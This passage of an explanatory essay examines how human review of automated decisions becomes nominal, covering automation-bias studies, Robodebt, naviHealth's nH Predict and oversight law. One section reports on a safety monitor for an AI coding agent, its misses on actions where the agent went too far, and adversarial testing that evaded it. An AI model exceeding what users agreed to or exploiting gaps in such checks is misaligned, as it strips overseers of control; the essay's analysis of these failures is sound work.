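A reviewer who checks recommendations, such as Dana with her graded applicants, faces a further difficulty because she has already seen the software's assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to overlook problems that the software fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. RealPage's customers had to write an explanation each time they rejected a recommendation, and this extra effort probably raised its acceptance rate.

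*No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, reports a 2025 University of Washington experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Four of the candidates, two white and two from another racial group, had about equally good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no advice or balanced advice. When a simulated AI recommended only candidates of one race, about 90% of participants' choices for well-paid jobs favoured that race, whichever it was. When the AI had a milder bias, taken from tests of real language models, participants reproduced it almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted towards them in some conditions.

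Participants were not professional recruiters, and since the four good candidates were about equal, following the AI did not lower the quality of their choices. The experiment therefore shows that people let an AI break ties, which is less alarming than hiring someone unqualified on its advice. The researchers excluded the cases where someone picked the unqualified candidate. But the harm from biased tie-breaking becomes visible only over many vacancies, so a recruiter who checks one shortlist at a time could approve every one without seeing anything wrong.

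Some of the problem is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which has little to do with machines. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2021 experiment in which doctors received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses under either label. In another experiment, psychiatric clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients. Machine recommendations made almost no difference overall, but when the recommendation was wrong, clinicians did worse than colleagues who had received none.

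If anchoring is the main problem, reviewers should write down their own answers before they see the AI's. This probably helps, but it doesn't fully prevent anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

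The 38 reversals are about 7% of all the assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, the experts gave in more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. But Barot cites research in which very short deadlines led people to follow the software more closely.

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an aircraft identification task and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Barot describes an experiment in which people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make mistakes turned to human forecasts, even though these were wrong up to twice as often.

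People do not always defer to machines. Whether they wrongly accept or wrongly reject advice probably depends a good deal on how much effort each takes. Someone identifying an aircraft can accept or reject advice equally easily, but someone who refuses an AI agent's request has to stop the work and explain what she wants instead.

### Bainbridge's irony

Engineers had a similar problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automated whatever they could because they considered people unreliable. This left operators to watch the automatic system and take over if it failed. Bainbridge argued that both jobs had become harder, and that operators may matter more as control systems become more advanced.

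Watching is harder because almost nothing happens. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small steps and reported its occasional double steps. Bainbridge concluded from these that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something so uneventful for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Reviewers can likewise write the compulsory note on a frozen bank account without paying attention to the case.

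Skills fade without use, which makes it harder to take over from a machine. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching a machine do this work, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. He also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. And he lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get.

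Bainbridge called checking a computer that makes better decisions than its operator "an impossible task". The operator cannot redo the computer's calculations in time, so she can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgment should win when they disagree.

An AI agent's user is more active than someone watching a dial, because she has to click on each request, and she knows better than the agent what she wants. But she gets less and less practice at the work itself. A programmer who has approved an agent's database commands for a year may no longer notice that one deletes the wrong table.

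### Does overseeing wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she hands over more of the work, she loses the knowledge she needs to judge it.

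Reviewer fatigue may also create a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may use it in training. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training can favour fluent, confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next review worse. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval no longer reflects how well the agent did.

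Some parts of this argument have much stronger support than others. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention falls within a session, although a break might restore it. Loss of skill over months is plausible and would be far harder to reverse, but Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on studies of other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early findings about people who write essays with AI. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. A company could test for skill loss by having its reviewers do the same task without AI every few months and comparing the results.

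Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. That is a real difference, but the psychiatry experiment offers some evidence of adaptation. Clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed the recommendations less often, although they resisted good advice as well as bad.

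Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, and 69% of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they interrupt, redirect or stop their agents. A 97% approval rate doesn't reflect these interventions.

### Letting software approve software

There is a strong case for replacing routine approvals with an automated check if the alternative is a tired person. An automated check does not become less careful with repetition, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that also removes some of the influences that mislead people. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot affect its decision. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter stops. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two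 stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

They also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up" a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards. It has since improved the check, but the August experiment compared it with typical testers, not with careful experts.

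An automated check can also give reviewers more time for difficult cases. If the company with 1,000 requests used a check that caught 89% of the harmful requests and wrongly stopped 0.4% of the harmless ones, the check would stop about 13 requests a day. The two reviewers could spend nearly an hour on each of those instead of 43 seconds.

The reviewers might still make the wrong decision. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model screened the assistant's 18 actions and sent ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. If the company's reviewers did the same, they would release about four of the nine harmful requests that the software had stopped. Counting the one the software missed, about five would get through. That is fewer than the 8.6 implied by the testers' catch rate, but more than the one that would get through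 if the software's refusals stood.

Leaving the software's refusals in place has its own risk, because a gap in an automated check exists in every account that uses it, whereas a tired reviewer's mistakes affect only her own queue. Attackers can also search for the gap. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

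People also look less often once the prompts stop. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default. A user who returns after several hours may struggle to work out what happened.

Replacing the reviewer also leaves nobody to answer for the individual decision. Wilson and colleagues list accountability among the reasons for keeping people involved, along with flexibility in different social settings and reasoning that others can challenge. An employee who knows her manager can ask why she approved a deletion may be more careful. But this benefit is small if she had 43 seconds and a prompt that hid what the deletion would do. Her name on the approval then mainly determines who gets the blame. It would be fairer to hold someone responsible for the check itself, including its rules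 and the errors it misses.

Software also lacks knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose Dana tells her assistant to delete last year's applications. One is from a woman who is about to complain of discrimination, which Dana knows only because a colleague mentioned it over lunch. The deletion follows Dana's instruction and breaks no rule, so an automated check limited to her messages and the tool calls would have no basis for stopping it. Dana would stop it if she read the approval request. Bainbridge noticed the same gap in written procedures. They cannot cover every possibility, so companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply the intelligence the procedures lacked.

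People seem to want to make such decisions themselves. Yan had 35 participants write rules in advance for whether an AI assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. But when the assistant then asked them about actions that went beyond its task, they approved two-thirds.

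## Why organisations remove the check

The company with 1,000 approval requests a day gave its reviewers 43 seconds for each one because a manager decided to pay for only two of them. Managers also decide what happens to a reviewer who keeps disagreeing with the software. They usually have understandable reasons for cutting back a check. Review costs money and delays work every day, while the errors it would have caught may not be discovered for years and often harm someone else.

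### What a review costs and who pays for an error

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Many treatments need prior authorisation, the insurer's approval in advance. In April 2021, a committee at UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, approved software to help staff review the requests. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence. In tests, the software had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. On 100,000 requests, that would save 10,000 to 17,000 hours, or a year's work for six to ten people. Patients also gain if they get an answer sooner.

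Another model that UnitedHealthcare tested that year sped up reviews but increased denials. According to the committee's minutes, the increase came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, and doctors could have tested it by re-examining a sample of the extra denials. But an insurer has little financial reason to look for its own wrongful denials.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims worth $10,000 each, and 50 of the denials are wrong. Reviewing every denial a second time costs $30 a claim, or $30,000 in total, and finds half of the mistakes, so patients get $250,000 worth of care. That care is worth far more than the reviews cost, but the insurer pays for both, so it loses $280,000, minus whatever it saves on appeals. A fine can change this calculation, but fines tend to come late. Regulators fined Bank of America $225 million nearly two years after it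 introduced its fraud filter.

Organisations are less likely to remove checks that save them money. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that CVS, another large insurer, calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for inpatient stays. In 2022, CVS put aside a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

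### Robodebt: from an officer's question to a debt notice

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2020, removed a check that cost money before anyone had shown that the system worked without it. The scheme used simple rules, not machine learning, to compare two sets of records, divide a person's income by a number of fortnights, and calculate a debt.

Catherine Holmes led the public inquiry, which published its findings in July 2023 in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Self Employed Australia, an advocacy group, reprints long extracts on its page *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

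The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, a compliance officer could examine the file, contact the person and require information from the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. That was about 289,000 a year, 14 times as many as before. The extra cases were weaker, and the Royal Commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the overpayments in those years.

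The department now asked the recipient to go online and explain the discrepancy. If she didn't respond, or accepted the tax office's figure, the software spread her reported income evenly over the period of employment. Officers had averaged income this way before, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate.

Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses his job, and correctly claims benefits for the second half. His employer's report lists him as employed for the whole year. The software therefore averages his income to A$1,000 for each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 for each of those 13 fortnights. His calculated debt is A$5,200, or A$5,720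 with the scheme's 10% penalty.

The recipient could cancel the debt by proving what he had earned each fortnight, perhaps five years earlier. If he was still on benefits and did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, the department automatically withheld part of his payments. If he had left the benefit system, it could take his tax refunds or money from his bank account, and software generated most of those orders too. Previously, an officer had to establish a debt before the department could act on it. Now the debt took effect unless the recipient disproved it, so in practice he had to do the checking himself.

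### The savings target and the warnings

The 2015 budget included about A$1.7 billion in predicted savings over five years from the package of measures that included the scheme. Those savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases, but the department's own pilot gave it good reason to keep them involved. The Royal Commission concluded that the pilot's results implied that, at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. That would be about 520,000 cases for the first three years of records.

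Senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. By that measure, a false debt counted the same as a real one until somebody overturned it. In their 2016 reports to the minister, the officials described unprecedented savings and left out staff's concerns.

In 2014, internal lawyers also advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not be a lawful way to calculate a debt. The proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services concealed the advice and presented the scheme as lawful.

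That January, a whistleblower in the benefits service had described officers who were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided. The government publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect, even though the department found it necessary to add a manual check. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In November 2020, it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) values that settlement at A$1.2 billion, though most of it was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, the government agreed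 to pay another A$475 million in compensation to settle an appeal that relied on evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised alleged debts against them. Those deaths led at most to reviews of individual cases, and neither department substantively reviewed the scheme in response.

### naviHealth: staying within 1% of the forecast

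An organisation can also keep its reviewers but penalise them for disagreeing with the software. NaviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, bought it in 2020. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients.

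Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers, the therapists and nurses who follow patients' progress. In 2022, the target was to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023, naviHealth reduced the margin to less than 1%.

The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so ten patients with a combined forecast of 100 days could stay for a total of 101. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, with a margin of less than five days. A nursing-home group described a patient with a forecast of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those extra days would be more than three times the case manager's margin, so the target could be met only if other patients went home earlier than forecast.

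Former employees told Ross and Herman that supervisors questioned people who sought longer stays and suggested retraining those who did so repeatedly. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, lost her job in 2023 after missing her targets. She had also missed deadlines for paperwork, so her case doesn't show whether someone would be dismissed for missing the length-of-stay target alone. In 2021, other staff complained that a doctor kept rejecting their recommendations for longer stays. A supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

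UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor encourages employees to do so. NaviHealth described the tool as a "guide" for planning a patient's care. It said the 1% target was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. The documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but the evidence of how managers enforced it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

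UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) argues that care coordinators, as the company now calls these staff, can approve care but cannot deny it. According to the memorandum, only doctors can deny care, and they decide each case without relying on nH Predict.

Even if every doctor follows that rule, the forecast can still influence denials. The company accepts that coordinators use it to help set review dates for a patient's stay, although they can choose other dates. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose her coverage that week, whereas a review on day 25 would give her eight more days to recover. The coordinator also assembles the file and decides whether to argue for more time, so a target that affects the coordinator's judgment also affects what the doctor sees.

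In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make it rational to rely on a system. This seems to describe naviHealth's coordinators better than automation bias does. They often believed the forecast was wrong and had professional reasons to say so, but each disagreement could count against them. RealPage put similar pressure on property managers who rejected the rents it recommended.

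### What nH Predict got right

Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Nursing homes had profited for decades by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is lower. In a 2022 paper, executives from UnitedHealth's Optum division reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. They were assessing their own product, and lower spending doesn't necessarily mean better care. Still, an insurer that ignored such savings would be wasting public money.

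UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% of prior authorisation requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The rise doesn't prove that nH Predict caused wrongful denials, because the company was introducing several kinds of automation at the time and some of the extra denials may have been correct. The figures also concern approval to start this care, whereas the length-of-stay targets concern when it ends.

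### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). His estate and another family sued in November 2023.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue, since UnitedHealthcare's policy documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that members paid premiums for a review process that nH Predict replaced.

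In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over performance reviews and pay data for the staff involved, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These records could show whether coordinators who disagreed with the forecast received worse reviews or lower pay. No court has yet decided whether the software replaced the doctors. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

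The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate also comes from the lawsuit. Potter explains that 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The error rate for all denials is therefore unknown, as it is at Cigna.

### The moral crumple zone

When a patient loses her coverage too early, the doctor who signed the denial is responsible on paper. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a light on their control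 panel had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

Vendors' disclaimers can unintentionally put an employee in this position. Suppose the contract for the fraud software at Ines's bank describes every score as advisory and makes the bank responsible for all decisions. The bank's procedures assign each decision to an analyst. The analyst can't see how the model weighs the data or change the threshold, and she has 200 alerts to clear. If she approves a wrongful freeze, the vendor can cite the contract and the bank can cite her name in the log.

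The vendor's argument is fair, since it can't know how each customer will use a score. Workday similarly says that its customers decide whom to reject. But assigning responsibility in a disclaimer doesn't give the analyst the time or information to exercise it.

The label "human in the loop" can have the same effect. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares its use to companies' exaggerated environmental claims. The paper notes that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That gave companies a reason to advertise a human role without making it substantial.

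A person who takes the blame isn't always a victim of the system. A doctor who signs thousands of denials without opening a file has a professional duty to object, even if the insurer sets the pace. A reviewer is most clearly a victim when she could not reasonably have reached a better decision with the time and information she had.

Robodebt left few officers to blame, so the blame fell on recipients. When the Ombudsman questioned averaging again in 2018, officials replied that they used it only where the customer had not taken the opportunity to provide information. Responsibility moved up the hierarchy much later, when the Royal Commission referred individuals for investigation in a sealed chapter. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported in 2026 that those investigations were complete.

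### A series of small edits

Robodebt was a national policy, and the proposal behind it misled ministers. In most organisations, nobody has to mislead anyone for a check to disappear. Here is how it could happen at Ines's bank over a year:

| Month | Change | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Analysts start approving freezes that the software recommends | The risk committee | It has approved the tool as "decision support" |
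| March | The alert screen opens with "freeze" selected | A software developer | It saves a click |
| June | Auto-accept goes on for scores of 90 or more | The fraud manager | There is a wave of thefts |
| September | The auto-accept limit drops to 75 | Her deputy | The queue is too long |
| December | Three analysts move to other work | The finance department | The queue is empty |

By December, all 500 alerts a day lead to freezes that no analyst has seen, and 400 of those freezes affect honest customers. The only document the committee approved still describes an analyst approving each freeze. An auditor would find the difference in minutes by comparing the document with the software's settings, but would see nothing wrong from the document alone.

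Each person can defend her own change. The deputy who lowered the limit probably thought of it as tuning, and the finance department had no reason to ask why the queue was empty. The committee could have objected to the whole sequence, but nobody brought it back to them because the tool wasn't being replaced. At naviHealth, likewise, moving from 3% to 1% meant changing one number in a list of performance goals, while UnitedHealthcare continued to promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

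Documents shared between organisations can also go out of date. The Australian tax office supplied the income data for Robodebt under a 2004 protocol that did not accurately describe how the benefits department was using the data. The Royal Commission found that the tax office had taken no specific steps to make sure every use was lawful, and the department's lack of openness frustrated the tax office's attempts to learn more. Knowledge of the process was split between the two agencies, much as it is between SCHUFA and the banks that buy its scores.

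The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. That requirement would have made it harder to leave the 2014 advice out of the proposal to ministers. It wouldn't apply to a change like the one at Ines's bank in September, when a deputy lowered a limit from 90 to 75 without writing a proposal.

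## How the law tells real review from nominal review

By December, nobody at Ines's bank looked at a freeze before it took effect, so those decisions would almost certainly count as automated. The legal question is harder when a person looks at every case, but only briefly.

Suppose an employer has 50 interview places and 1,000 applicants. Software ranks the applicants and proposes inviting the top 50. A recruiter called Tom opens all 1,000 files, spending ten seconds on each and less than three hours in total, and changes the outcome for ten people, or 1%. Whether his employer has automated its hiring depends on which law applies, because the laws set different tests for his review.

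### Did a person really take part?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rule at issue in the SCHUFA and Uber cases, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

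Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an employer cannot escape the rule by having just anyone click "confirm", even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines require oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam court took a similar view in its judgment against Uber.

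In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a company automate a decision that a contract makes necessary, even if a person could make it. The proposal is part of a data and cybersecurity package, separate from the recent changes to the EU's AI Act, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The Commission's text keeps the word "solely", so employers and courts would still have to decide whether having a reviewer like Tom means a decision is not "solely" automated.

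The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate someone. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

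The Act put the word "meaningful" into the law itself, but it also made automation easier. Employers may now automate most decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the ICO will withdraw the previous version once it has finalised the new one. For recruitment, the ICO expects "active and genuine" human involvement by someone who can change the outcome before it takes effect, according to Chambers, a legal directory. Even a careful review by a recruiter would therefore not count if it took place after the rejection emails had gone out. A draft impact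 assessment from the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, are more specific about the reviewer. They cover technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently based on that analysis.

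These conditions cover the competence, information and authority parts of the working test for real review, but not time. Tom's employer could argue that he is a trained recruiter with the file open and full power to overrule the software. An applicant would reply that nobody can analyse a career in ten seconds. She would probably be right, but the rule sets no minimum review time.

Even if Tom's review fails the test, his employer might not have to let applicants opt out of the automated decision or appeal it. California generally requires a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. This requirement does not apply to hiring software that only assesses ability to do the job, provided that it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer would still have to notify applicants and explain the decision.

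### Did the software influence the outcome?

Colorado's law depends less on whether a person took part than on what the software contributed. The state passed its first AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

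Colorado's new law applies when software "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, an output would be trivial only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental." Under the second, an output would also be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role, which gives employers more room to argue that the law does not apply to them.

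Both versions included a presumption that the software influenced the decision if its output was about the person affected, the decision-maker saw that output, and the outcome matched it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, notes that this would cover a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the necessary knowledge and authority independently analysed substantial other information.

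Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules before the law takes effect (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The 6 October interim draft of those rules adopted the second definition and kept the presumption, according to Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

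In Colorado, human review happens mainly after the decision. A person who gets a bad outcome can ask for "meaningful human review" where commercially reasonable. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes this review in unusual detail. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers may not steer or retaliate against the reviewer, and the reviewer may not use decision-making software to help with the review. The company must keep timestamps, a record of the evidence the reviewer could see, and the reviewer's written reasons.

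However, one of the draft's examples allows a much less thorough review. A shop refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the cut-off, and she asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and upholds the refusal without having to examine the underlying evidence. The customer learns that the software applied the rule correctly, but nobody considers whether the rule suited her case.

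Business and consumer groups want to move the rules in opposite directions. The Chamber argues that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision and that the interim draft still demands more than that. EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules in comments they submitted in October.

### Could the person have overseen the software?

The EU's AI Act regulates hiring software as high-risk whether or not a recruiter makes the final decision. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

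Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the system's design to let overseers "remain aware" of it. This is sensible but probably not enough. In the University of Washington hiring experiment, even people who rated the AI's recommendations as poor sometimes shifted towards them. A warning on Tom's screen might make him more suspicious of the ranking, but he would still have only ten seconds to check it.

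These requirements were due to apply to hiring software in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts.

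### Ten seconds a file

Here is how each test would probably treat Tom's review:

| Law | Are the decisions automated? | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably | Whether Tom weighed the relevant data and had a real influence on the results |
| UK Act of 2025 | Very probably | The same, plus how far the decisions relied on profiling |
| California's rules | Probably | Whether he analysed the files as well as the ranking |
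| Colorado's law | It applies even if Tom decides, and the draft rules presume influence in the 990 unchanged cases | Whether he independently analysed substantial other information |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | It applies either way | Whether the software's design and Tom's training and authority made oversight possible |

Tom's ten-second reviews count against him more than his 1% override rate does. A low override rate can mean that the ranking is good, but nobody could expect him to find its mistakes in ten seconds.

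The employer's logs could change this assessment if ten seconds is only an average. Tom might have spent three minutes on each of 30 borderline applicants and under five seconds on each of the other 970. He may then have given the 30 a real review, but almost certainly not the 970. Because each applicant's case is a separate decision, the employer would need a record for each file, not just an average. The records should include which documents Tom opened and why he made each of the ten changes.

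A better test would be to give a random sample of 100 files to two other recruiters who cannot see the ranking. If both disagree with the software about the same ten people, it is probably making about 100 mistakes in 1,000 files, and Tom is correcting at most ten of them. The test needs two recruiters because one recruiter's disagreement may be a matter of taste.

Applicants have none of this evidence. Colorado's presumption helps them by making the employer produce it. In the Uber case, the company also had to show what its reviewers did.

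### Why a nominal reviewer pays

Under the GDPR, the UK's Act and California's rules, real human involvement exempts a decision from the rules on automation. This gives companies a reason to provide review that only looks real. At $40 an hour, Tom's review costs about $110, while spending four minutes on each file would cost nearly $2,700. If regulators accept the cheaper review, or never examine it, the employer also avoids paying for notices, explanations and appeals.

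The rejected applicant can end up worse off than if the employer had openly automated the decision. In the UK, open automation would give her the right to respond and to have a person intervene. If the employer convinces her that Tom made the decision, she loses those safeguards, even though Tom gave her application only ten seconds of attention.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) includes this kind of regulatory arbitrage among the ways the law encourages companies to put a person into an automated process. Companies also try to influence what the law counts as real review. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, asked Colorado to presume that its law does not cover general-purpose AI tools "where a human retains full decision authority", even if the person refers to the output. Under that proposal, Tom's formal authority would be enough to create the presumption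 if the ranking came from a general-purpose chatbot.

Colorado's draft rules reduce the incentive because adding a reviewer who agrees with the software does not help the employer. Crenshaw objects that the rules also discourage genuine review. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption just as Tom does, so the rule "penalizes accuracy".

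The objection is partly right. A careful recruiter who agrees with good software 95% of the time would trigger the presumption in 950 of 1,000 cases. Unlike Tom, she could rebut it with her notes, but writing 950 sets of notes is expensive. Some employers might accept the legal duties and drop the recruiter. Still, this seems a smaller problem than rewarding employers for hiring Tom, since an employer that openly automates its decisions at least has to tell applicants that it does.

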